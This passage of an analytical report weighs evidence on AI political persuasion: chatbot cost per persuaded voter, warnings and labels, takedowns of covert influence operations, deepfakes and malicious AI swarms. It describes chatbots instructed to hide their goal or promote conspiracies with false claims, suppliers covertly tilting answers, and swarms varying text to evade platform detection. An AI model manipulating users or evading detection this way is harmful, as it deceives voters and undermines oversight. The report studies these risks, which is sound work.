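Chen and colleagues estimate that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports almost the same range, $48 to $75, from the journal version. A "persuaded voter" here is one additional person who supports the policy, not one additional vote for a candidate.

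For the chatbot, the researchers tried three ways of finding people to talk to:

- An unpaid advertisement on Meta's platforms cost $199.74 and reached 14,523 accounts. It led to 650 clicks and 55 conversations in which the user wrote at least one statement. With five cents of computing for each, a conversation cost $3.68.
- An advertisement offering a dollar cost $96.35, plus $168 in gift cards, and led to 102 such conversations at $2.64 each.
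- On Prolific, a conversation cost about $2.39 including fees and computing.

They then divided each price by 5 percentage points, the effect that remained at the five-week follow-up, and got $74, $53 and $48. These figures already account for fading over the first month. A reader who took $48 as the cost of an immediate change and then applied a one-month retention figure would count that fading twice.

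The 5-point figure is approximate. The researchers describe the effect on support for the tuition policy as about 13 points immediately and 5 points a month later, but they report 15.5 and 6.9 for that question in their supplementary data. The rounded figures are closer to the average for all three immigration questions, which was 12.4 points and then 5.3. If the effect after a month is 6.9 points, the range is $35 to $53.

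What counts as a conversation affects the estimate more. In the campaign that offered a dollar, 59% of the people who opened the chat wrote nothing. The estimate excludes them, but it counts a person who wrote one line the same as a survey participant, who typically wrote four. Only 73 people wrote at least twice, and counting only them raises the cost from $53 to about $73.

The figure for ordinary campaigning starts from the same 5 points. Participants in the survey had to watch the video, so the researchers asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of its effect would survive as a YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip. The median answer was 14%, and the answers ranged from 1% to 60%. The researchers used the 1%, which leaves 0.05 percentage points. They also used a high price, $50 per thousand showings, which practitioners gave from their experience of the 2024 election,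 although Google's own figures ran from $2.70 to $8.10. The result is

*$50 ÷ 1,000 ÷ 0.0005 = $100*

These choices make advertising look expensive. With the median expert's 14% and the same $50, persuading a voter through advertising would cost about $7. The chatbot is assumed to keep 100% of its survey effect. If it also kept only 14%, its cost would rise to between $340 and $530. No measurement justifies using 14% for a chatbot, and someone who chooses to type a reply is probably paying more attention than someone waiting for a video to start. Still, the claim that chatbots are cheaper depends on treating the two methods differently, and the researchers acknowledge that they may be overstating the chatbot's effect.

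Their other conclusion, that ordinary methods are easier to scale, is better supported. YouTube estimated that a month-long campaign could reach 42 million people, which would produce 21,000 supporters at 0.05 points each. Prolific had about 110,000 active users in the United States, and a conversation with every one of them would produce only 5,500. Meta has a far larger audience, but so few people responded that the average gain was about 0.044 points per person who saw the paid advertisement, slightly less than the 0.05 assumed for the video. If the median expert is right about video, the gain per person reached is about sixteen times as large on YouTube as on Meta.

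### The cost of a change that lasts

The calculation by Chen and colleagues is an example of a more general formula:

*Cost per durable belief change = cost of one completed conversation ÷ (share converted × retention)*

The share converted is the immediate increase in the share of people who hold the view, measured against a control group. Suppose a conversation costs $2.64 and converts 13% of people, and 38% of that effect remains after a month. The campaign then gains about 0.05 lasting supporters per conversation (0.13 × 0.38), at a cost of $53 each.

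The same formula gives the cost at any date for which there is a retention figure. The table uses 13% throughout. For retention, it uses 38% at one month and the 14% that Hackenburg and colleagues found after a gap of typically ten months.

| How the campaign finds people | Cost per conversation | Immediately | One month | Ten months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | $2.39 | $18 | $48 | $131 |
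| Meta, with a dollar offered | $2.64 | $20 | $53 | $145 |
| Meta, unpaid | $3.68 | $28 | $74 | $202 |

The ten-month column is only an illustration, because it combines yes-or-no answers from Americans who talked to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with how much average scores faded among British participants who talked to newer models. The retention figure is also imprecise. Across its confidence interval, the ten-month cost ranges from about $70 to $900. Newer models might convert more people initially, which would lower every figure in the table. The pattern is more reliable than the dollar amounts, and it shows that a change lasting most of a year costs several times as much as one lasting a month.

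A campaign could save money by waiting until the last month, but advertising prices tend to rise as a big election approaches. With these figures, a conversation one month before the vote is better value than one ten months before, unless it costs more than about 2.75 times as much.

For Scenario A, the formula needs an effect on votes. If we replace 13 with the 1.4 to 2.1 percentage points that Lin and colleagues found for American presidential candidates, and use one-month retention and Meta's prices, an additional vote would cost roughly $330 to $680. This assumes that voting intentions fade at the same rate as views on immigration, which we can't confirm from the retention figures above.

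Finding enough people to talk to may limit such a campaign more than money does. In a country with ten million voters and a referendum on an obscure policy, where the more generous 5 points might apply, a gain of one percentage point means 100,000 more supporters. At $53 each, they would cost $5.3 million, which many campaigns could raise. But an effect of 5 points means the campaign would need two million conversations. At the response rate for Meta's paid advertisement, it would have to show the advertisement to about 160 million people, sixteen times the electorate. The cost per voter would also rise, because the people who respond most readily come first, so a figure measured on a hundred conversations can't be extrapolated to millions.

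### Why attention costs more than computing

Chen and colleagues spent $2.39 to $3.68 per conversation, of which five cents, or 1% to 2%, paid for the AI. On the most expensive route, free computing would lower the cost per persuaded voter from $74 to $73, while halving the cost of advertising would lower it to $37.

AI removes the cost of the persuader's labour. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues paid professional canvassers £140 an hour, or about £33 for a typical 14-minute conversation. They set the rate high to get the canvassers' best work, but even someone on £12 an hour would cost £2.80 per conversation. The person being persuaded also earned about £12 an hour, so their time cost another £2.80, which a cheaper persuader would not reduce.

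Computing could become a larger share of the cost if chatbots wrote more. The AI in those experiments wrote about 1,800 words in a typical conversation, seven times as many as the chatbot Chen and colleagues used. At the same price per word, that would cost about 35 cents. If the model also wrote twelve candidate replies at each turn and the operator sent the best, the cost would rise to about $4, roughly as much as the attention costs. But that technique made commercial models only about 0.6 points more persuasive, so a campaign would usually do better to spend the money on finding more people.

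Persuasion would cost far less for an actor who already has people's attention. If the owner of a popular assistant could hold a full persuasive conversation with its users for five cents, with the same effect, each change of view would cost about $1 if counted after one month and less than $3 if counted after ten months. This is the strongest economic reason to take Scenario B seriously. But the owner might not be able to change views at that price, because the calculation assumes an open conversation about the policy, and hidden persuasion had a far smaller effect in Kalla's experiment. The owner might also lose customers who noticed, which could cost far more than the computing.

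Repeated conversations could lower the cost for an ordinary campaign too, because it has to find each person only once. Suppose it paid $3.68 for the first conversation, and the same person came back without being paid once a month for nine months, with each return conversation costing the campaign five cents. If those conversations kept the effect at its one-month level of 5 points, the total of $4.13 per person would put the cost of a supporter at ten months at about $83 instead of $202. Both the unpaid returns and the sustained effect are assumptions. Talk2AI doesn't show that further conversations maintain an effect, and few of the people who saw Meta's unpaid advertisement were willing to have even one conversation.

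## Testing the effect against detection, warnings and opposing messages

The prices worked out so far are for a campaign that meets no obstacles. In practice, the audience may detect it, a regulator may require a warning, a platform may delete its accounts, and opponents will probably respond with their own messages. These obstacles affect different terms of the formula, so each needs its own test.

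| Resistance | What it reduces | What a test must measure |
|---|---|---|
| The audience notices | Effect per person exposed | Whether people recognise the AI, its false claims or its aim, and whether those who do are harder to persuade |
| Someone adds a label or warning | Effect per person exposed, and perhaps the share willing to talk | Opinion change after the same message with and without the label, assigned at random |
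| A platform or AI company removes the campaign | Share reached | What fraction of campaigns the company catches, and how many people they reach first |
| An opponent answers | Share surviving opposition | Opinion change among people who hear one side, the other side, both or neither |

Noticing and resisting are separate, because a person can recognise a sales pitch and still buy the product.

### What people notice by themselves

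People generally know when they are talking to a chatbot. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) asked 1,500 British adults whom they had just talked to. Between 98% and 99% said an AI, even among those who had seen no label. People are less likely to recognize a written message as AI-generated. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed some Americans a short argument by GPT-4o without naming an author. Only 31% thought an AI had written it, 39% thought a human had, and the rest were unsure.

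False claims are much harder to spot, as 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues showed. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had a correlation of just 0.05 with participants' suspicion of lying, so it explained only about 0.25% of the variation in suspicion. Participants also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

The correlation may understate what people notice, because it compares a general impression with a rough measure of accuracy. A human persuader who made four claims and got one wrong would score 25% inaccurate, whether the mistake was trivial or outrageous. If the researchers had asked people to mark the claims they doubted, they might have found them better at spotting errors. But most listeners probably take away only a general impression from a conversation.

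Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) make a more direct comparison in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it. In the first experiment, belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the AI promoted the theory and fell by 12.1 points when the AI opposed it. An automated fact-checker classified 26.5% of the promoting AI's claims as clearly false, compared with 11.8% of the opposing AI's. Participants still rated the promoting AI's arguments as stronger (4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84) and considered the two AIs about equally unbiased.

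This may be partly because each participant had picked a theory they half believed, so one AI agreed with them and the other contradicted them. Large shifts were still more common towards the truth. When the AI argued against the theory, 16% of participants shifted by 40 points or more, compared with 7% when it argued in favour.

### Why a label fails and a warning helps

In July 2024, Gallegos and colleagues had 1,601 people read an argument for one of four little-discussed policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. They randomly assigned readers to be told that the author was an expert AI model, that the author was a human policy expert, or nothing about the author. The text for each policy was the same under every label. Almost everyone who saw the AI label believed it. Support rose by 9.7 points on average, and the difference between the AI label and no label was 0.1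 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to +2.0.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested whether labels reduce a chatbot's persuasive effect. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI. In the week before the rule took effect, participants talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. Opinions moved by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points when participants saw the EU's label for AI-generated content. They moved by only 6.3 points in another group, which saw the same label together with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order not to reveal its goal.

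Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that the plain label failed because it told people something they already knew. That can't be the whole explanation, because most readers in the earlier experiment didn't know an AI had written the text, and the label made no difference to them either. A simpler reading of both results is that people see a hidden motive, but not AI authorship, as a reason to reject an argument. Participants who saw the instructions argued back more, found the conversation more manipulative and favoured stronger penalties for the campaign.

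The size of that reduction may depend on the secrecy. Everyone in the experiment knew that the chat came from a campaign promoting the policy, so the aim was hardly a surprise, but the order to conceal it may have been. A campaign that was open from the start would have no such order to reveal, and an honest statement of its aim might cause a smaller reduction. Kalla's experiment is consistent with this, because a single conversation with an AI that openly tried to persuade people still moved support by 21 percentage points.

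Such a disclosure also relies on the persuader to describe its own instructions truthfully. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a warning that a school, a regulator or a website could give without knowing anything about the particular chatbot. The warning was a short notice that chatbots can have instructions to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side of an issue. Participants then had at least three exchanges with an AI that argued against their view, or in a random direction if they began near the middle. The 1,992 people in the first experiment discussed housing with GPT-4.1, and the 1,216 in the second discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5.

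Orchinik and Rand combined the two experiments and estimate that the warnings reduced opinion change by 48% (confidence interval 37% to 59%). Some participants in the second experiment also learned which side the AI would take, but this made no detectable difference. The warnings did not significantly lower people's trust in AI generally. This matters because a warning that made people dismiss accurate answers would also do harm.

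The figure of 48% is less certain than its narrow interval suggests. The general warning reduced opinion change by 1.8 points in the first experiment and by 3.2 points in the second, where the result narrowly missed statistical significance. Combining the experiments in points instead of percentages gives a reduction of 2.1 points, about a quarter of the 8.4 points by which unwarned participants moved on average. The two averages weight the experiments differently, so a quarter isn't a better estimate than a half, but the gap shows how much the figure depends on the method. The warning's effect may also be underestimated, because people with strong views often give a more moderate answer the second time they are asked. Some of the 8.4 points may therefore not be persuasion, and the warning may have removed a larger share of the points that were.

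Nobody knows how long the protection lasts. Participants read the notice just before the conversation and gave their opinions just after it. Orchinik and Rand report no later follow-up. People who see the same notice every day may stop reading it, as many do with cookie banners. Both experiments also required participants to keep talking for a few exchanges. In ordinary life, a warning might have a larger effect by discouraging people from having the conversation at all.

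If a warning halves the effect per person, a campaign pays twice as much for each supporter. Chen and colleagues estimated a cost of $53 for a change lasting a month, which would rise to about $106. That would hurt the campaign in Scenario A without stopping it, and a law could require the warning. In Scenario B the owner has a strong incentive not to disclose its own tilt, so users would have only a general warning, which they would have to remember while asking about something that doesn't look like an argument.

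### How many covert campaigns companies catch, and who saw them

Removing a campaign limits its reach only after somebody finds it. AI companies can cut off the people who write the material, and social media platforms can cut off the accounts that spread it. The most detailed public record comes from OpenAI, whose *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company disrupted more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025. KIOS's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) reports that it stopped ten operations in one three-month period. Both totals include scams and other misuse, so the number of influence campaigns is smaller.

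OpenAI rates influence campaigns on the six-category Breakout Scale. A Category 1 campaign stays on one platform and nobody else picks it up, while a Category 5 campaign has drawn a public response from politicians or other prominent people. The table lists campaigns from 2025 and 2026. The 2025 figures come from case studies by OpenAI (2025), the June 2026 figures from OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), the August figures from Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts posing as a fake Israeli think tank*, and the October 2026 figures from CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*.

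| Campaign | Reported | Category | Visible reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop News | 2025 | 3 (in a 2024 report) | YouTube videos averaged 5,100 views; no post on its main X account had more than four retweets |
| Nine-emdash Line, from China | October 2025 | 2 | Little or no engagement with most posts |
| Tech and Tariffs, from China | June 2026 | 1 | Little or no engagement with most posts |
| Data Center Bandwagon, from China | June 2026 | None given | Little authentic engagement |
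| International Burke Institute, from Russia | August 2026 | Low 3 | Low view counts; Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers |
| Fake journalists, from Iran | October 2026 | 4 | Nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets |
| Fake research centre in Latin America, from Russia | October 2026 | 5 | Politicians in several countries commented |

Campaigns that relied on their own social media accounts mostly failed to find an audience. OpenAI found that the only replies to a post from the Nine-emdash Line campaign often came from the campaign's other accounts. The Iranian operation's articles appeared in real publications, but its social media comments typically drew likes, views and replies in single or double digits, many of them from the operation itself.

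AI-written posts can reach many people if a popular account publishes them. A campaign linked to the Russian network Rybar used ChatGPT to write seven posts from a single prompt, and six accounts published them, according to Dagens' *ChatGPT accounts linked to Russian network used to fuel covert influence campaign*. The accounts had between 827 and over 600,000 followers. One post had more than 150,000 views, while another had 57. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) attributes engagement mainly to the accounts' popularity. This fits Tappin's argument that audience size varies far more than persuasiveness.

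The two highest-rated campaigns reached audiences through established institutions, but AI mattered more to the Iranian campaign than to the Russian one. The Russian operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, according to KIOS's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). They claimed to have posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. A Polish news outlet covered one event, and a far-right member of the European Parliament then suggested banning entry to Bandera's admirers. All of this could have happened without a chatbot. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI let the Iranian operation produce writing authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which a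 similar operation would have struggled to do a few years earlier.

Some of this evidence comes from people with a motive to exaggerate. The Russian operators asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for, and OpenAI could not confirm all of the operators' claims. The Breakout Scale measures how far a story travels, not whether anyone believes it. A politician's response is a sign of attention, but it doesn't show how many voters in Poland or Peru changed their minds about Ukraine.

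Removal can come late and may not last. The Iranian articles appeared over about 15 months, from July 2025 to October 2026, before OpenAI announced the ban. One outlet has since taken down the fake authors' pages, but one persona's posts were still on the community pages of Daily Kos, an American news site, when NPR reported the story. OpenAI exposed Stop News in 2024, but the operation was active in 2025. Operators who lose their accounts can open new ones or switch to another company's model.

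### What the reports leave out

These reports cover only detected campaigns, and undetected ones may have been more skilful and influential. Choosing which cases to publish creates the opposite bias. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and Anthropic says it picked the most notable cases rather than typical ones. The report's influence cases include three Iranian state-aligned accounts, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. The published cases don't show which bias is larger.

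An AI company also sees only what people do with its own models. OpenAI noted in June 2026 that China's strategy for such operations favours Chinese models that operators can run on their own computers, where no outside company can monitor the output. A social media platform might still notice the accounts, but it may not know whether a model wrote the posts, or which one.

Researchers could estimate how many campaigns escape detection by comparing two independent lists of detected campaigns. Suppose one company found 20 campaigns on a platform, another found ten, and five appeared on both lists. The first company caught half of the campaigns on the second company's list, so if it catches half of all campaigns, there are about 40. Biologists estimate fish populations in a similar way. The method assumes that the companies search independently, but in practice they share tips, which makes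 their lists overlap more and the estimate too low. A platform could also run harmless test campaigns and record how many its staff catch and how quickly.

The reports indicate that many covert campaigns have used AI and reached almost nobody, while a few have reached real audiences through established media. The number of successful campaigns that nobody has found is unknown.

### What happens when somebody answers

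Dennis Chong and James Druckman (2007), in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, tested how people respond to opposing messages. They gave people different combinations of frames, which are arguments that draw attention to one side of an issue, about limits on urban growth and a rally by an extremist group. The rally, for instance, could be framed as a matter of free speech or of public safety. The quality of a frame mattered more than how often people saw it, and competition between frames changed their influence but did not remove it.

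Their later paper, *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), varied the timing of opposing messages. The messages cancelled each other out when people received them together. When days or weeks separated them, most people gave more weight to the latest one, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. But people who thought carefully about what they heard tended to keep the opinion they had formed first.

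The closest test with AI comes from the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues. After the AI had promoted a theory, the researchers told participants that it had misled them and gave them a second conversation in which an AI rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. In a second experiment, with an ordinary version of GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points after the first conversation and fell by 15.4 after the correction.

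Corrections will rarely have such favourable conditions outside the experiment. Everyone received one within minutes, from an AI that knew exactly which claims to rebut, along with the researchers' admission that the earlier conversation had been deceptive. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the admission from the effect of the counterarguments. A rival campaign can't make the other side admit to deception, and it won't know what a chatbot told each voter. Many arguments about tax or immigration also contain no single falsehood to correct.

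Replies to persuasion can work quickly. AI conversations reduced belief in new conspiracy theories within days of the events that inspired them, according to *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026). It is much harder to reach the people who were persuaded. If a reply completely undoes the persuasion but only a tenth of those people hear it, 90% of the effect survives.

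There seems to be no study that measures the net effect of opposing AI campaigns across a population. Even a smaller experiment would help. Researchers could randomly assign voters to hear an AI argue for a policy, an AI argue against it, both, or neither, with a delay of an hour for some and a month for others. Replacing one of the AIs with a human canvasser would show whether a person can win back someone a chatbot has persuaded. Until somebody runs such a test, any number in the formula's last term is an assumption.

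### Whether opposing campaigns cancel

The main argument for expecting little net effect is that any party can buy the same technology. If AI makes both sides' persuasion twice as effective, neither gains on the other.

Opposing campaigns can cancel each other out even if few voters hear both sides. If one person in a hundred replies to each campaign's texts, and people reply to each independently, only one person in 10,000 will talk to both chatbots. But if one chatbot wins 20,000 voters and its rival wins a different 20,000, the election result is the same as if neither had existed. Scenario A therefore depends on the difference between the two campaigns' gains. A campaign that would gain one point unopposed makes a net gain of only 0.4 points if its rival gains 0.6.

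The argument's weakness is that it assumes the two sides are equal. Hackenburg and colleagues think wealthy companies, campaigns and governments may get the most capable systems and use them most widely, but they also point out that cheap persuasion could help small charities and activists compete with richer opponents. The response rates for advertisements and texts suggest that money to buy attention would usually matter more than access to a slightly better model.

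Timing can give one side an advantage even when both have identical tools. Suppose each campaign moves the same voters by ten points, one a month before the election and the other on the last evening. If about 40% of an effect remains after a month, the earlier campaign has four points left and the later one has ten. Both sides know this, so both will try to speak last, and the advantage may go to whichever has the staff and money to reach more people in the final days.

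Control of the model is a more serious problem. Hackenburg and colleagues note that even if everyone has equal access, the companies that supply persuasive AI can decide which positions it will argue for. Costello and colleagues measured the effect of such a decision by telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. Its ability to raise belief in conspiracy theories fell from 11.9 points to 4.6, while its ability to reduce belief hardly changed (12.9 points before, 11.0 after). A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories.

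The instruction in that experiment favored the true side, but the result also shows that whoever sets a model's instructions can weaken one side of an argument by more than half while leaving the other nearly intact. A supplier could do something similar to a political party's case, perhaps by making the model refuse some requests or answer them halfheartedly. The party could respond by using a freely available model, since Hackenburg and colleagues had earlier trained a small one to be about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o.

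That remedy works for a campaign that finds its own audience, as in Scenario A. In Scenario B, the assistant's owner also controls access to its users, and opponents may not know that its answers are tilted. They would first have to detect the tilt, for example by asking the assistant the same questions every week, and then reach its users through another channel.

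## Testing the claim that a population could lose trust in news and evidence

In Scenario C, most adults in a country stop changing their minds in response to any news source or published evidence. The persuasion experiments covered so far mostly measured how far people moved towards a position on one policy, candidate or conspiracy theory, and people who heard new claims generally did move.

Many such effects together would not produce Scenario C. If a chatbot changes someone's mind about immigration, then taxes, then nuclear power, each time by presenting facts, that person has responded to evidence three times. If anything, the success of fact-heavy chatbots and of corrections to conspiracy theories suggests that people are far from ignoring evidence.

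A test of Scenario C has to measure both trust and updating. Trust is how much people say they believe a newspaper, a broadcaster or a statistics office. Updating is how much people change a belief when they receive evidence, and researchers can measure it by giving everyone the same accurate report. If the report moves estimates of the crime rate by ten points in a control group, but by only four points among people who have spent a month seeing many fakes, the fakes have cut updating by 60%.

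Someone who tells a pollster that the media lie may still believe particular news reports, such as football results. Lower trust can also be an improvement if people lose trust only in unreliable sources. So a study has to measure doubt about true reports separately from doubt about false ones.

### Flooding people with fakes

One proposed route to Scenario C is to show people so many fakes that they doubt everything. For this to work, fakes would have to make up a large part of what people see, and seeing them would have to lower belief in true reports as well as false ones. The doubt would also have to last and change what people read or do.

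The closest test of the first effect on trust is *Exposure to Higher Rates of False News Erodes Media Trust* (Altay, Lyons and Modirrousta-Galian, 2024). The researchers asked 2,735 Americans to judge the accuracy of news headlines and varied the share of false ones from 17% to 83%. An earlier version of the paper (Altay and colleagues, 2023) reports 49,158 judgments in total, or 18 per person, so some people saw about three false headlines and others about fifteen. Those who saw a higher share of false headlines trusted the news less afterwards.

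That supports the direction of the argument, but the experiment used an extreme dose of fake news. Jennifer Allen and colleagues estimated in *Evaluating the fake news problem at the scale of the information ecosystem* (2020) that fake news made up 0.15% of Americans' media diet and news of all kinds at most 14.2%, so fake news was roughly 1% of the news people consumed. Their data predate generative AI, and the share may have risen since, but it would have to rise about seventeenfold to reach even the lowest dose in the experiment. Participants also had to read every headline, whereas people can close a feed they find full of rubbish.

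A field experiment at the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* shows what readers do when they have that freedom. In *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026) report that 17,199 people, 94% of them subscribers, took one of two short quizzes in early 2025. One group tried to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones and got 28% of the answers right, barely better than guessing among the four options. The control group tried to identify where real photographs had been taken.

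The AI quiz increased people's worry about misinformation by 0.31 standard deviations and reduced their trust in every outlet the researchers asked about, including the newspaper itself. The 2025 working paper by Campante and colleagues reports a fall in trust of 0.1 standard deviations, while the 2026 slides report 0.05. The figures seem to differ because they use different measures of trust. The regression results imply a fall of about 0.05 for a typical outlet and 0.1 for the average across all six. On the original scale, trust in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* fell from about 2.91 to 2.89 out of 3.

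Yet people who had taken the AI quiz then read the newspaper more. Their daily visits rose by 2.5% over the next three days compared with the control group. After five months, they were about one percentage point more likely to still subscribe, which meant roughly a third fewer cancellations. Campante and colleagues explain this with a model in which fakes make every source less reliable but affect careful sources less, so a reader can trust a newspaper slightly less and still need it more.

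This study is the best evidence against the idea that awareness of fakes drives people away from news, though its participants already valued the newspaper. Heavy readers accounted for the extra visits, while light readers showed no change, and the sample included very few people who read no newspaper. One of the researchers also works for the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, which has an obvious interest in the result. A follow-up survey of a different sample of 1,683 people in February 2026 found no remaining effect on concern about misinformation.

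The effect on trust is also much smaller than Scenario C requires. Suppose 40% of adults trust the news and levels of trust across all adults follow a bell curve. A fall of 0.05 standard deviations would reduce that share to about 38%. Reducing it to 10% would take a fall of about one standard deviation, which is twenty times as large. Repeated exposure might produce a fall of that size, but the follow-up found no evidence that the effect of a single quiz lasts long enough for repeated effects to accumulate.

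Trust can also shift from one kind of source to another. In experiments reported in *How News Coverage of Misinformation Shapes Perceptions and Trust*, reading about misinformation lowered trust in news on social media but raised trust in print news. *Misinformation in action*, which combined surveys with browsing records, linked exposure to fake news with lower trust in mainstream media but, among moderates and conservatives, with higher confidence in political institutions. People who already distrusted the press may have sought out fake news, so the browsing data don't establish causation. Still, the pattern looks more like a shift in whom people trust than a loss of trust in everything.

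Individual deepfakes (realistic fake videos of real people) seem to have even narrower effects. According to PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations*, a fake video of Nancy Pelosi made American viewers think worse of her but did not make them support the Capitol riot. Watching it twice hurt her reputation more but did not make the video's claims more believable, and most of the effect faded within a week.

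### When politicians call true reports fake

Fakes could also undermine true reports indirectly, by giving people an excuse to deny them. Once the public knows that convincing fakes exist, a politician can dismiss a genuine recording as fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this benefit the "liar's dividend." To support Scenario C, such lies would have to make people doubt other reports as well as the one being denied.

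*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested both effects in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read a report or watched a video about a real scandal involving one of four former politicians. They then saw either no response from the politician or an invented statement dismissing the story as fake. One version of the statement stressed how hard it has become to know what is true, and another blamed political opponents.

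The lie raised support for the politician when used against written reports, by 0.17 standard deviations when it appealed to uncertainty and by 0.21 when it blamed opponents. In the first experiment, the share of people who opposed the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. The lie mostly failed against video, with a significant gain in only one of four comparisons.

One of the experiments comes close to measuring how people update their beliefs. When Schiff and colleagues asked whether the politician had made the offensive remark, 44% of people who saw no response believed he or she had, compared with 35% to 36% of those who read a false denial. The false denial therefore reduced the share who believed a true report by about a fifth. Earlier experiments with a vaguer question found no clear change, so this result is less certain than the one on political support.

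The lie had no detectable effect on trust in the media in any of the four experiments that compared it with silence. Trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after the lie than after an apology, but it was also 0.09 lower after a plain denial that didn't mention fake news. The most likely explanation is that an apology raises trust by confirming that journalists got the story right. Among participants who saw no response, only 23% to 33% trusted the media, so trust had limited room to fall. Participants shown the lie also read just one such claim, and a politician who repeats it daily for years might do more damage.

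It is also unclear how much the dividend depends on modern fakes. Politicians who called a story misinformation gained only 0.06 standard deviations more support than those who simply denied it, a difference that chance could explain. They may just be benefiting from lying, as politicians did before AI-generated video existed.

A smaller study suggests that video may offer less protection than it did. In early 2024, Grohmann, Halle and Appel showed 182 people in Germany, most of them students, genuine footage of an American state politician whose speech was slurred (*Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, 2026). Viewers who then read a false claim that the video was a deepfake rated the politician's leadership about 4.2 out of 7, compared with 3.0 among those who read an apology. The first group was also more likely to think the footage had been manipulated.

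The apology makes this hard to compare with the American experiments. It confirmed the accusation that the politician had been drunk, so the harm done by confessing may explain part of the gap. The study had no group in which the politician kept silent. Grohmann and colleagues again found no effect on general trust in the media, but with so few participants they could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. People who thought the video was fake trusted the media less, but they may have distrusted it before the study.

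### AI accounts that simulate public agreement

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes a different route. It defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, work across platforms and need little human supervision. Platforms caught older networks of fake accounts because the accounts posted similar text at similar times. A swarm could give each account its own slang, interests and posting habits.

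The argument depends on people treating one another's opinions as evidence. If 101 people judge a question independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if one operator controls all 101 accounts, their agreement is no better evidence than a single opinion. Someone who can't see the operator will treat it as 101 opinions and may change their mind. A swarm of such accounts could therefore enter several communities at once and make a fringe view look like common sense in each.

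Scenario C could follow if the operation were exposed. Schroeder and colleagues argue that once people learn that machines produce much of what they read online, they may stop trusting both platforms and one another and retreat into private groups. Some operators might even welcome being caught. A swarm could also spread doubt directly, using thousands of accounts that pose as citizens to question an electoral commission or a statistics office over many months.

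Schroeder and colleagues call these harms "conditional claims", and their paper contains no experiment. They cite evidence for some parts of the scenario, including that AI has shifted firmly held beliefs in conversation and that committed minorities have changed what a group does. In the best-known experiment on such minorities, Damon Centola and colleagues found that about a quarter of a group could overturn an established convention (*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, 2018). But the convention was a made-up name for a face in a photograph, and participants earned money by agreeing with one another. People have more reason to resist changing their minds about whether an election was honest.

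The nearest real case, Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, gives the theory little support. Schroeder and colleagues themselves note that 1% of users received 70% of the exposure and that the operation had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. But they argue that it also aimed to sow distrust, which those outcomes don't measure, and that human operators could not adapt as fast as AI can. Both points are fair, but they show only that the theory could still be true despite the null result.

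In October 2026, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, which examines the risk in Mali and Ethiopia, found no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale, though the technology they need is becoming cheaper and easier to obtain. It distinguishes swarms from simpler campaigns, in which people use AI to write posts or centrally manage fake personas. Most of the operations that AI companies have exposed look like these simpler campaigns.

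The argument also combines two effects that an operator could not produce at once in the same audience. False agreement persuades people only while they believe the accounts are human, but trust begins to collapse when they stop believing it. An operator could therefore get only the first result and then the second. People who stop trusting strangers online may also turn to sources they can hold to account, and Schroeder and colleagues list greater reliance on verified outlets as a possible counter-trend. In the German experiment, people similarly read the newspaper more even though they trusted it slightly less.

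An experiment could test most of this on a copy of a social media site. Researchers would vary how many of the replies under a post came from coordinated AI accounts, then measure what participants believed, what they thought other people believed, and how they reacted to an unrelated accurate report. Telling half of the participants about the accounts afterwards would separate the effect of seeing false agreement from the effect of learning that it was false.

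### Control of the assistants that deliver the news

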